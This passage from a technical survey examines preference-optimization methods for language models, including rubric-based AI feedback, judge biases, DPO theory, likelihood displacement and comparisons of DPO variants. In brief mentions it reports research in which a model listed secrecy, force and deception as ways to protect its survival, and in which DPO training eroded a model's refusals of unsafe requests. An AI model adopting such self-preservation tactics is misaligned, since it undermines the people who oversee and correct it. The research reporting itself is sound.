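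AI feedback later became more specific with rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers, often written for a single prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used OpenAI models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, based on reference answers. Each criterion was marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A judge scores each new answer on these criteria, and reinforcement learning uses the total as its reward. Lambert presents this as the latest stage of AI feedback, which began as a way to replace human preference labels and now extends reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Like the direct scoring that Lee and colleagues tried, training with rubrics is a borderline case of preference optimization.

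The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics as useful even where a program can check the final answer, because a right-or-wrong reward does not penalize bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. It cites work in which combining rubric rewards with verifiable rewards worked better than using either alone. If this holds up, rubrics do something that human preference labels were not doing in these recipes. The stronger-teacher objection applies here too, because in *Rubrics as Rewards* large models write the criteria from reference answers and then supervise smaller models. A fair test would need to include, for comparison, a small model trained only to imitate good answers to the same questions.

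*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small trial in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored a 4-billion-parameter model's responses during training, using about seven expert-written criteria per prompt. Judging 50 training steps cost about $12. The average score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. Because the reward itself fell, this looks more like unstable training than overoptimization. A check with another company's model as judge found a change in the same direction as the gain, but the result was inconclusive.

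### Biases of model judges

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) sums up a common view of human feedback as noisy but fairly unbiased, and of AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias". Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias. A large dataset will still show which answer people prefer even if one annotator in four makes a careless mistake, but if a judge always picks the longer answer, a larger dataset only trains the policy more thoroughly to favor length.

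*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews findings that AI judges favor answers in certain positions, longer answers, their own answers, and answers from models of the same family. They favor models of the same family even when they grade with rubrics. A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, gets around this by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank other judges give the same answer. The Qwen model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, even though it placed them first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so a simple count of first places would have missed the bias. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, and removing the rubric did not weaken it. The judges seem to rank text higher when it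 resembles their own, whether or not the model that wrote it is named.

This is a problem for the best reply to the stronger-teacher objection, because that reply depends on the judge and the policy being the same model. When both candidates come from the policy, as in Constitutional AI, the judge cannot favor one because of who wrote it, but it may still favor the one more typical of its own writing. The risk is greater when developers mix answers from several models, or when they train and test a model with the same judge, as Sharma and colleagues deliberately did.

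Scoring answers one at a time has a different weakness, because model judges often give several candidates the same rating (*RewardBench 2*, 2025) and a tie provides no training signal. Human judges are imperfect too. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that annotators' ratings of two answers disagreed with their direct choice between them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and model annotators.

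### A new problem or a new part?

AI feedback does fairly well on the five questions. Cost and evasion were real failures before the method existed. The change is in the protective belt, and the programme's own heuristic had pointed toward it, since Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI assistants help people judge. Bai and colleagues went beyond that proposal by leaving people out of individual judgments of harm. Their main prediction was public before the test and roughly came true, although "competitive" is a vague target and the closest test came from the same company. No rival programme announced the result first.

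The notation of Liu and colleagues shows most clearly why AI feedback might be seen as only replacing the human judge. The probability that a model prefers one answer replaces the probability that a human does, and everything after that stays the same. On summaries and helpful dialogue, AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback and cost less. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues, the designers of a constitution still build some of their own preferences into it, so human judgment moves from many annotators to the few people who write the principles.

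The argument that AI feedback solved a new problem relies on harms that human labels had missed. When Kundu and colleagues asked a model trained for helpfulness how it would protect something essential to its survival, it listed secrecy, force and deception. A reward model trained with AI feedback on five such traits detected them far better than one trained on ordinary human labels, and it also detected some traits outside the five. But nobody had asked the human annotators about these traits. The experiment shows that a model can cheaply provide feedback on traits that people have not labeled, but it does not show whether people would have judged them badly if asked. The resulting assistants also answered "No" to nearly every question about their beliefs and desires, so they may have learned to decline such questions more than to hold better views.

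The evidence for model judges is good where human labels are scarce. They have supplied usable supervision for harmlessness, for unusual traits and for open-ended questions in medicine and science. The evidence is much thinner where human labels are unreliable because people can't tell which answer is better. The main reason is that nearly every test takes human opinion as the standard, so it can't show that a model judge is right where people are wrong. Crowdworkers had agreed on the 500 pairs that Kundu and colleagues used, and human evaluators decided the comparisons that Lee and colleagues ran. A better experiment, which none of the studies above ran, would compare training on a model's judgments with training on people's, using questions that people tend to judge badly but whose answers someone can check later.

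## Did direct preference optimization predict anything, or only cut the cost?

DPO's supporters mostly recommend it because it needs less computation than RLHF and its training is more stable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists both advantages. They concern the training process rather than how the trained models behave. DPO did make one prediction about the models themselves, that a simple classification loss would produce models as good as those from reinforcement learning. The evidence for it is mixed. Researchers later learned more surprising things about DPO, often while looking for its faults.

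### What the 2023 paper proved and measured

Rafailov and colleagues proved that developers lose nothing in principle by dropping the separate reward model. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy. Each group of equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that equals β times the log-ratio between some policy and the reference model. A search over policies therefore covers every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can describe. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every possible answer some probability, as ordinary language models do. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, added that DPO and RLHF have the same optima even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model,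 provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite.

Rafailov and colleagues then tried DPO on three tasks. The first was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied both the preferences and the final scores, so they knew the true reward. At every level of KL divergence, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even when PPO trained on the true reward.

The second task was summarizing Reddit posts with a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. In a direct comparison of the two methods, people chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose it 54% of the time if its instructions mentioned concision and 47% if they didn't, so the wording of the instructions changed the result by more than the advantage being measured. When the same models summarized news articles, which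 neither had trained on, the gap against human-written summaries was wider, with DPO winning 36% of the time and PPO 26%.

The third task, dialogue, had no working PPO model to compare with. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public one but found no setting in which it beat an untrained baseline. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" included no tests on models above 6 billion parameters and left open how DPO would compare with an explicit reward model on unfamiliar inputs. It also left open what overoptimization would look like without a reward model, and whether a slight decline late in the dialogue training was an example of it.

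The theorem gave reason to expect that DPO would match PPO. That was a worthwhile prediction in 2023, when the most successful methods all used reinforcement learning. But it gave no reason to expect DPO to beat PPO. If two methods aim at the same optimum and one gets closer, the other was probably set up badly, so DPO's better result on film reviews may be due as much to how PPO was run as to DPO itself.

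### Why the same optimum can give different models

The proof that the two methods produce the same policy applies to an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons that cover every answer and an optimizer that finds the exact minimum. In that case, DPO makes no prediction of its own, because no test of the policy could favor either method. Developers have a fixed set of comparisons that covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the proof does not show that the methods produce the same policy in practice.

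Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, equally likely under the reference model. The dataset compares only A and B, and A wins three times out of four. With β = 1, any policy that writes A three times as often as B fits these data perfectly. Here are three of them:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | DPO loss | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
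| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

DPO's loss is the same for all three policies, even though the last is six times as far from the reference model as the first and almost always produces an answer that nobody has judged.

RLHF has the same problem. Each of these policies is also optimal for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well. A reward model that scores C the same as B leads to the first policy, and one that scores C about 4.6 points above B leads to the last. The comparisons don't determine C's score, so RLHF relies on whatever score the reward model gives it. During reinforcement learning, however, RLHF samples answers like C from the policy and applies the KL penalty to them. DPO's loss doesn't include C, so C's probability depends on how training on A and B happens to change the network.

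Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a proof that every policy PPO can find also minimizes DPO's loss, and that DPO can find policies PPO cannot. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it relies on a reference model that gives one answer a probability of exactly zero, which the 2023 theorem rules out. Their small experiment, with eight prompts and eight answers, is more persuasive. DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such answers low, even though its reward model had also overrated some of them.

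Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, state the general rule. If a policy minimizes DPO's loss, it still does so after its probabilities for the answers in the data are reduced by a common factor and the freed probability is spread in any way over answers outside the data. They contrast this with RLHF, but they assume RLHF has the true reward, which no developer has.

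If DPO has any facts of its own to predict, they must concern limited data and imperfect training, which the proof leaves out.

### Does overoptimization need a reward model?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) returned to the question the DPO paper had left open. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β and the losses from DPO, SLiC and IPO. SLiC's loss stops widening the gap between two answers once the gap is large enough, and IPO's pushes the gap toward a fixed size. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

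Win rates rose and then fell under all three losses as the policy moved away from the reference model. When β was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models peaked after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately. IPO declined the least, and hardly at all at the largest model size.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these curves surprisingly well when win rates replace gold scores. Its typical error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fits about as well, and the law for best-of-n has that form. The experiments therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall, but they do not show which formula describes the curve.

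They also found that the rewards implied by a policy gave little help in deciding when to stop training. A policy trained with DPO implies a reward for every answer, but for DPO and SLiC, how accurately these rewards predicted the judges' choices had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries.

The 2023 theorem gave good grounds for predicting all this. If the policy is implicitly a reward model trained on the same comparisons, it should share a reward model's errors. But Rafailov and colleagues only raised this as a question in 2023, and in 2024 they still found the result puzzling in some respects. Gao and colleagues had already measured the pattern in RLHF in 2022. By Lakatos's rules, the discovery belongs to that earlier work, and DPO's developers extended it to a new case.

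### What happens when preferences are nearly certain?

In 2023, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a weakness in DPO's equations. If judges always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can produce that 100% preference only if A's reward is infinitely higher than B's. An infinite difference in reward outweighs any KL penalty, so the best policy never produces B, however large the penalty's weight β is.

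Few preferences are unanimous, but small samples can make them look that way. If 80% of people prefer A, three judges will all choose A about half the time, and a single judgment always looks unanimous. DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model may therefore be ineffective with the kind of data developers have.

They proposed IPO to prevent this. IPO sets a target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two log-ratios, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. If A always wins and the reference model finds both answers equally likely, IPO's best policy writes A 62% of the time at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's best policy writes A every time at both settings.

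Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explained why RLHF might overfit less than DPO. Developers deliberately keep reward models from fitting the data too closely, so the scores never approach infinity and the KL penalty stays effective. DPO loses this accidental protection. Their experiments used toy problems with at most four answers and no language model. In the simplest problem, DPO learned to always choose the winning answer at every β they tried.

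The 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues were a good test, because a different group ran them on real language models after the argument was public. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same β and overoptimized less, as the argument implies. But the argument also implies that β should hardly matter for DPO, and a larger β clearly reduced drift under all three losses. This is presumably because one pass through the data ends long before the gap gets near infinity.

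So critics made this prediction, and it partly came true. DPO gets the credit only if we count DPO and IPO as successive theories in one series. IPO's remedy is also incomplete because, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, it controls the ratio between the probabilities of two answers but not either probability itself. Both can still rise or fall together, as in the table above.

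### Can the preferred answer become less likely?

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues described DPO's update as making preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. In 2024 several groups noticed that both often become less likely. The loss permits this because it depends only on the gap between the two, but nobody seems to have expected it.

Rafailov and colleagues offered an explanation in 2024. Developers usually first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its outputs. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, log(π/π₀) equals minus the KL divergence from π₀ to π. This average is zero at the start of training and negative once π differs from π₀. Some fall in the log-probability of the preferred answers is therefore an ordinary result of training, and in their experiments the summaries at first improved as the fall grew.

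In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this fall in the preferred answer's probability, which they named likelihood displacement, can also do serious damage. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained Google's Gemma 2B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and the words that became more likely included "yes" and "Yeah". In another model, OLMo 1B, the same training cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01.

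The effect was just as strong in a realistic setting. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Its refusal rate on those requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model was fairly safe to begin with, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. As with "No" and "Never", lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and some of that probability went to answers that complied.

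Their theory explains why. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding. If two answers have similar embeddings, an update that lowers the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. Razin and colleagues turned this into a similarity score that anyone can calculate before training by adding up the embeddings along each answer and comparing the totals. Pairs with high scores should cause the most displacement.

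Razin and colleagues tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. Pairs with low scores made the preferred answers more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, one of which earlier researchers had suggested as a cause, failed to identify the harmful pairs. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate as intended.

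That is a new prediction with a successful test, and a rival explanation did worse. It counts for somewhat less because the prediction and the test appeared together. The prediction also draws little on the idea behind DPO. The 2023 proof treats a policy as a table of probabilities and leaves out embeddings, and Razin and colleagues' analysis also covers IPO and several other losses.

Kim and colleagues have since proposed a somewhat different account. They proved that, if answers did not affect one another, a step of training would raise an answer's probability whenever it wins more often than the model currently predicts. The preferred answer became more likely after one step on a single pair, but many preferred answers became less likely after one step on a large dataset, which they attribute to similarities in meaning between answers. Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments show that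 training on a single pair can also make the preferred answer less likely if it continues for more steps.

### DPO against PPO

Xu and colleagues thought earlier comparisons had been unfair to PPO. Academic benchmarks favored DPO, yet the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude had used reinforcement learning. They found that PPO's performance depends heavily on a few settings, including large batches and a reference model that is slowly updated toward the policy instead of staying frozen. With these settings, PPO beat DPO in all their tests, from dialogue to programming.

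Xu and colleagues' most striking result is in competitive programming, where a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, against 16.4% for DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode. But AlphaCode did not use DPO, so this mainly shows that PPO can work very well. They also found that DPO performs worse when the answers in the dataset differ from those the model would write, and improves when developers reduce the mismatch.

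Hamish Ivison and colleagues found a smaller gap between PPO and DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%.

Kim and colleagues argue for online DPO, which addresses the mismatch directly. After each round of training, the developers collect comparisons of new answers, and the latest policy becomes the reference model for the next round. In their experiments, repeated rounds with better answers gave better models. Online DPO gives up some of DPO's simplicity, because the model has to generate text between rounds and someone has to judge it. The results also suggest that some of PPO's advantage comes from training on fresh answers, regardless of the loss function. Lambert's preference for reinforcement learning in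 the 2026 textbook indicates that the gap has not closed in practice.

The results fit poorly with the prediction that DPO would match PPO. DPO was ahead in 2023, and PPO was ahead in both 2024 studies, by margins that depended on the task and the tuning. These results don't refute the theorem, because anyone can blame a disappointing result on limited data or poor settings. For the same reason, a close result would not have confirmed much. The results still support a looser claim, new in 2023, that a method without reinforcement learning can come close to one with it.

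### Which comparisons are worth training on?

Two later predictions concern the data. DPO's gradient determines how much each example changes the model. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that the gradient for a prompt can be no larger than a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This variance measures how widely the predicted preferences vary across pairs of answers to the prompt, and it is near zero if every pair is close to 50–50.

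Suppose the preference probabilities for one prompt are all 0.45 or 0.55, and for another all 0.1 or 0.9, with a mean of 0.5 in both cases. The variances are 0.0025 and 0.16, a ratio of 64. The ceiling on the gradient grows with the cube root of the variance, so it is four times as high for the second prompt. A question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" gets much the same answer every time, so the model can learn little from it.

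Guo and colleagues predicted that developers could drop low-variance prompts. Using the human annotations in UltraFeedback, they found that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance produced a better model than training on the full dataset. This result is useful and follows from DPO's mathematics. But they took the idea from earlier work on RLHF, which had shown that training stalls when rewards vary too little. They also estimated the variance with a separate reward model, which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

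The other prediction is Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one. It also appeared earlier as a reply to the stronger-teacher objection.

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Some of the smaller model's answers may have been better, but the preferred answer was never better than what the larger model could already write.

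| Training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Imitating its own answers | 62.7 |
| Preferring its own answers to the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| Preferring the smaller model's answers to its own | 63.2 |

The gain is only 0.4 points, but the reversed pairs lowered the score, so the direction of the preference seems to matter. In the headings experiment, pairs with equal numbers of headings left the model almost unchanged, at 6.1 headings per answer compared with 5.9 before. Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. The difference between two teachers can point in the right direction even when each teacher is misleading. In their larger experiments, however, the method worked only when the better answer in a pair was not much worse than the model's own.

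Of the results here, this one has the best claim to be a novel fact, even though a pilot experiment and hints from two 2024 papers prompted it. Nobody had derived it from DPO in 2023, although the loss depends only on differences between the answers and does not require the preferred one to be good.

A reward model also learns only from differences, so RLHF might benefit from weak pairs in the same way. The main experiments used DPO, and a fair test would be to train a reward model on the same pairs and then run PPO against it. If PPO gained as much, the discovery would be about learning from comparisons in general and would not depend on removing the reward model.

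Delta learning may also be a useful form of likelihood displacement. In both cases, training on two answers moves a model toward text that resembles neither. Llama 3.1 became slightly better than its examples, while Llama 3 began to comply with requests that both of its examples had refused. Razin and colleagues' score predicts how much probability will leave the preferred answer, but they could not say in general whether that probability would move to better or worse answers.

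## Did the dozens of DPO variants make progress?

Nearly every DPO variant was introduced with a criticism of DPO and benchmark results that favour the new loss. The results are hard to compare because each group of developers used its own models, data and settings. Lakatos would also have asked whether the idea behind a new loss predicted anything beyond the fix it was designed to make. The table applies that question to eight well-known variants.

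| Variant | Failure it answered | Change to the loss | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | The penalty on drift stops working when preferences look unanimous | Aims for a fixed gap between the two log-ratios | Less drift than DPO at the same β |
| KTO | Pairs are harder to collect than single ratings | Scores each answer against a baseline | Good/bad labels can work as well as pairs |
| ORPO | Supervised fine-tuning makes rejected answers more likely too | Adds a comparison of odds to next-token training | One training stage is enough |
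| SimPO | DPO's implied reward does not match how models generate text | Uses average log-probability per token and a target margin | Training needs no reference model |
| R-DPO | Answers grow longer | Adds a term for the difference in length | None beyond shorter answers |
| DPOP | The preferred answer can become less likely | Penalizes any fall in its probability | Nearly identical pairs do the most harm |
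| Cal-DPO | DPO controls the gap between two rewards but not their level | Pulls each implied reward toward a set value | None beyond better scores |
| cDPO | Some labels are wrong | Assumes that each label is wrong with a small probability | None beyond tolerance of bad labels |

Two of these losses show how small the changes can be. Write h for the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B. DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), and IPO's is

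loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the log-ratios were +2 and −3, so h is 5. This equals IPO's target, so the IPO loss is zero and training on this pair stops. The DPO loss is still 0.47, and further DPO training would keep increasing h.

SimPO's loss has no reference model:

loss = −log σ( (β/|A|) log π(A|x) − (β/|B|) log π(B|x) − γ ),

where |A| and |B| are the answers' lengths in tokens and γ sets the target margin. Suppose A has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and B has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −160 and −100, so B looks far more likely simply because it is shorter. Averaging reverses the order. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the expression inside the logistic function is 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, and the loss is 1.04. The two averages must differ by more than γ/β, here 0.5, before that expression becomes positive.

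*DPO Unchained* (2025) explains mathematically why the variants are so similar. It builds preference losses from two component losses. ORPO keeps one of DPO's components and replaces the other, while IPO does the reverse. This framework makes new variants easy to write, but it falls short of a positive heuristic in Lakatos's sense because it gives no reason to expect that the next variant will train better models.

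### What happens when every method is tuned?

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods using the same starting model and data. For each method, they searched over at least six values of β, usually with several learning rates. The project took about 651 GPU-days.

The table shows each method's best results. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers with those of another model, and the scores here are corrected for answer length. The mathematics scores are averages over six sets of problems. "Pairwise" and "pointwise" refer to an important difference in how the loss treats the two answers.

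| Method | Type | AlpacaEval 2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Mathematics (Qwen2.5 14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 31.0% |
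| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 30.8% |

Preference training helped a great deal, but the choice of loss among DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO hardly mattered. Their AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 0.8 points, so the largest lead over DPO, 1.4 points, could easily be noise. None of the other three beat DPO in mathematics.

SimPO's prediction holds up in this test, because a tuned SimPO roughly matches DPO without a reference model. ORPO's prediction holds up less well. In a separate experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, ORPO in its original one-stage form scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and then trained it with only the odds comparison, the score rose to 24.1%, against 23.4% for DPO. In a further experiment, giving ORPO an adjustable β added 3.5 points. Both changes gave ORPO features that DPO had from the start.

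A variant can still be useful if it is easier to tune, because some developers can afford only a few training runs. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2025) finds that DPO, SimPO and a length-normalized DPO perform about equally well at their best settings. At other settings, their performance varies in very different ways, and length-normalized DPO is more stable and produces shorter answers.

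### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The methods in the table differ in the score they give an answer. Most use DPO's log-ratio, while ORPO and ASFT use the odds of writing the answer. This made no consistent difference. It mattered more whether the loss compares the two scores or judges each one separately. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores, the simplest versions are

pairwise loss = −log σ(s(A) − s(B)),

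pointwise loss = −log σ(s(A)) − log σ(−s(B)).

If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected one 2, the pairwise loss is 0.31 and the pointwise loss is 2.18. Lowering both scores by 2.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, leaves the ranking and the pairwise loss unchanged but reduces the pointwise loss to 0.95. Pointwise training therefore pushes the model to correct the overall level of the scores for each prompt, as well as their order.

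Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this correction uses up capacity the model could have used for difficult pairs. If so, the type of loss should matter only for tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has capacity for both jobs on an easy task and makes little progress with either loss on a very hard one. Their results roughly fit this prediction. Pairwise and pointwise methods scored about the same at summarizing Reddit posts, where all but one method won over 90% of comparisons. Their scores also overlapped when a 3-billion-parameter model trained on harder, more varied instructions. But with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one.

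If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise methods would take the top four places about 1.4% of the time, because there are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight methods rank highest. This assumes that the researchers chose the grouping before seeing the scores.

Two further experiments are more convincing because they changed only the type of loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scores used by two other variants, AlphaPO and f-DPO, and built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. The pairwise version scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and the gaps were larger in the larger model.

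They also tested the explanation on very small neural networks with one to eight hidden units, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. With unmodified scores, both types of loss ranked answers equally well. When they raised both scores for half of the prompts, pointwise training removed some of this bias and ranked answers less accurately in medium-sized networks. The difference disappeared in the larger networks.

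Lakatos asked for this kind of result, an explanation with further consequences that someone tested. But its novelty is limited, because Gorbatovski and colleagues proposed the explanation for a pattern they had already seen, and they note that earlier research on ranking search results had often found pairwise losses more robust than pointwise ones.

### Twenty variants and the risk of false positives

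*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested more losses on a narrower task. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO and 19 variants, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to grade-school math problems. DPO-trained models solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO scored highest at 53.9%, followed by DPOP at 53.6%, and SimPO scored lowest at 38.2%.

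ORPO's lead has a p-value of 0.013, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 75 tests. But Li made 19 comparisons with DPO. At the 0.05 threshold, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive even if no variant differed from DPO. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the 19 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%.

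Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, in this case 19, to give about 0.0026. This keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% or less even when tests are not independent, as was true here because all 19 used the same DPO runs. ORPO and DPOP miss the stricter threshold. Only SimPO still differs significantly from DPO, and it performed worse.

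This protection makes real differences harder to detect. Li calculates that five runs per method gave an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, but that can't be right if ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the test. Li also estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, although 16 of the 19 variants differ from DPO by more than that on average. Although no variant clearly beat DPO, the study does not show that the losses are interchangeable.

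A software bug further weakens the evidence. Repeated runs were supposed to use the data in different orders, but the bug gave them all the same one. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical in all five runs. Li fixed the bug and retrained four of the methods three times each, along with a model that only imitated correct solutions. The ranking stayed the same, but every IPO run now beat every DPO run, with averages of 52.2% and 49.1%. The imitation model did best, at 54.4%. ORPO and DPOP both contain a term that supports the probability of the preferred answer, so they may have done well because the preferred answers here were correct solutions worth copying.

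### Why was SimPO both worst and best?

The ranking of the methods in Li's study changed at 7 billion parameters. SimPO solved 85.8% of the problems, DPO 83.9%, IPO 81.4% and KTO 80.2%. Li attributes the reversal to model size.

SimPO ranked first partly because those scores count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, SimPO scored 81.0%, behind DPO at 85.0% and also behind IPO and KTO. Li also trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, whereas the main experiments on smaller models adjusted all the weights. Li found that LoRA made little difference at 3 billion parameters but lacked the resources to check at 7 billion.

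The settings may explain SimPO's poor result in the smaller model. Li writes that each variant used its published default settings, but lists β = 0.1 for both SimPO and DPO. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, while SimPO averages them. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so SimPO needs a much larger β to have a similar effect. In the tuned experiments of Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO's best β was indeed larger, at 10 times DPO's for short summaries and 100 to 400 times for longer answers. On mathematics with Qwen2.5, SimPO's best β was 20.

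Li also set γ to 0.5. With β at 0.1, this gives SimPO's loss a target difference of 5 between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. To reach it, the model would have to make a typical token of the preferred answer about 150 times as likely as one of the rejected answer. The one significant result among the 19 may therefore reflect these settings more than SimPO itself.

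Li's study also covers only one family of models and uses no human preferences. On harder mathematics and general knowledge, the methods scored within about half a point of one another. But on general knowledge they also scored close to the untrained model, so there was little improvement to compare across losses. Independent replication is especially desirable because Li is the sole author.

### A broader comparison

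Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms, including several that use reinforcement learning. They searched over three settings for each algorithm in more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger model compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model.

DPO won 69% of these comparisons on both summaries and dialogue. IPO matched it on summaries but won only 51% on dialogue, and KTO won 57% on summaries and 59% on dialogue. None of the DPO variants in the study beat it on either task. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers and favors those that score above the group's average, beat DPO on summaries with 75% and did about as well on dialogue with 68%.

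These figures are too noisy to rank methods with similar scores. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge was right only 70% of the time. They also used online DPO, which may do better than the usual version. KTO's results are some evidence against the hope that good/bad labels work as well as pairs, though KTO and DPO scored nearly the same in Li's experiment.

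The three studies differ on which variant comes second or third, and none finds a variant that reliably beats DPO. R-DPO is largely untested in these studies. Li lists an "RDPO" but describes it as a robust divergence penalty, so it is probably a different method.

### How β changes the step size

Developers usually treat β as the price of moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β should allow more movement. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed in August that β has a second effect. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to the gap h is

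slope = −β · σ(−βh).

Since β multiplies the slope, it also changes the size of each training step. A very small β penalizes drift only weakly, but it also makes the steps so small that the model barely moves.

Kruzhilov turns this into a rough model of where training stops. Suppose that training on a pair effectively ends once the size of the slope falls below some tolerance τ. Solving for the gap gives

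h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1).

If β is at most 2τ, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the policy stays at the reference model. The gap is widest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks for larger values. Experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same rise and fall. The policy hardly moved at the smallest β, and its KL divergence per token reached 0.83 at β = 0.002 but 0.54 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov estimated τ from the same experiments, so the position of the peak was fitted to the data rather than predicted in advance.

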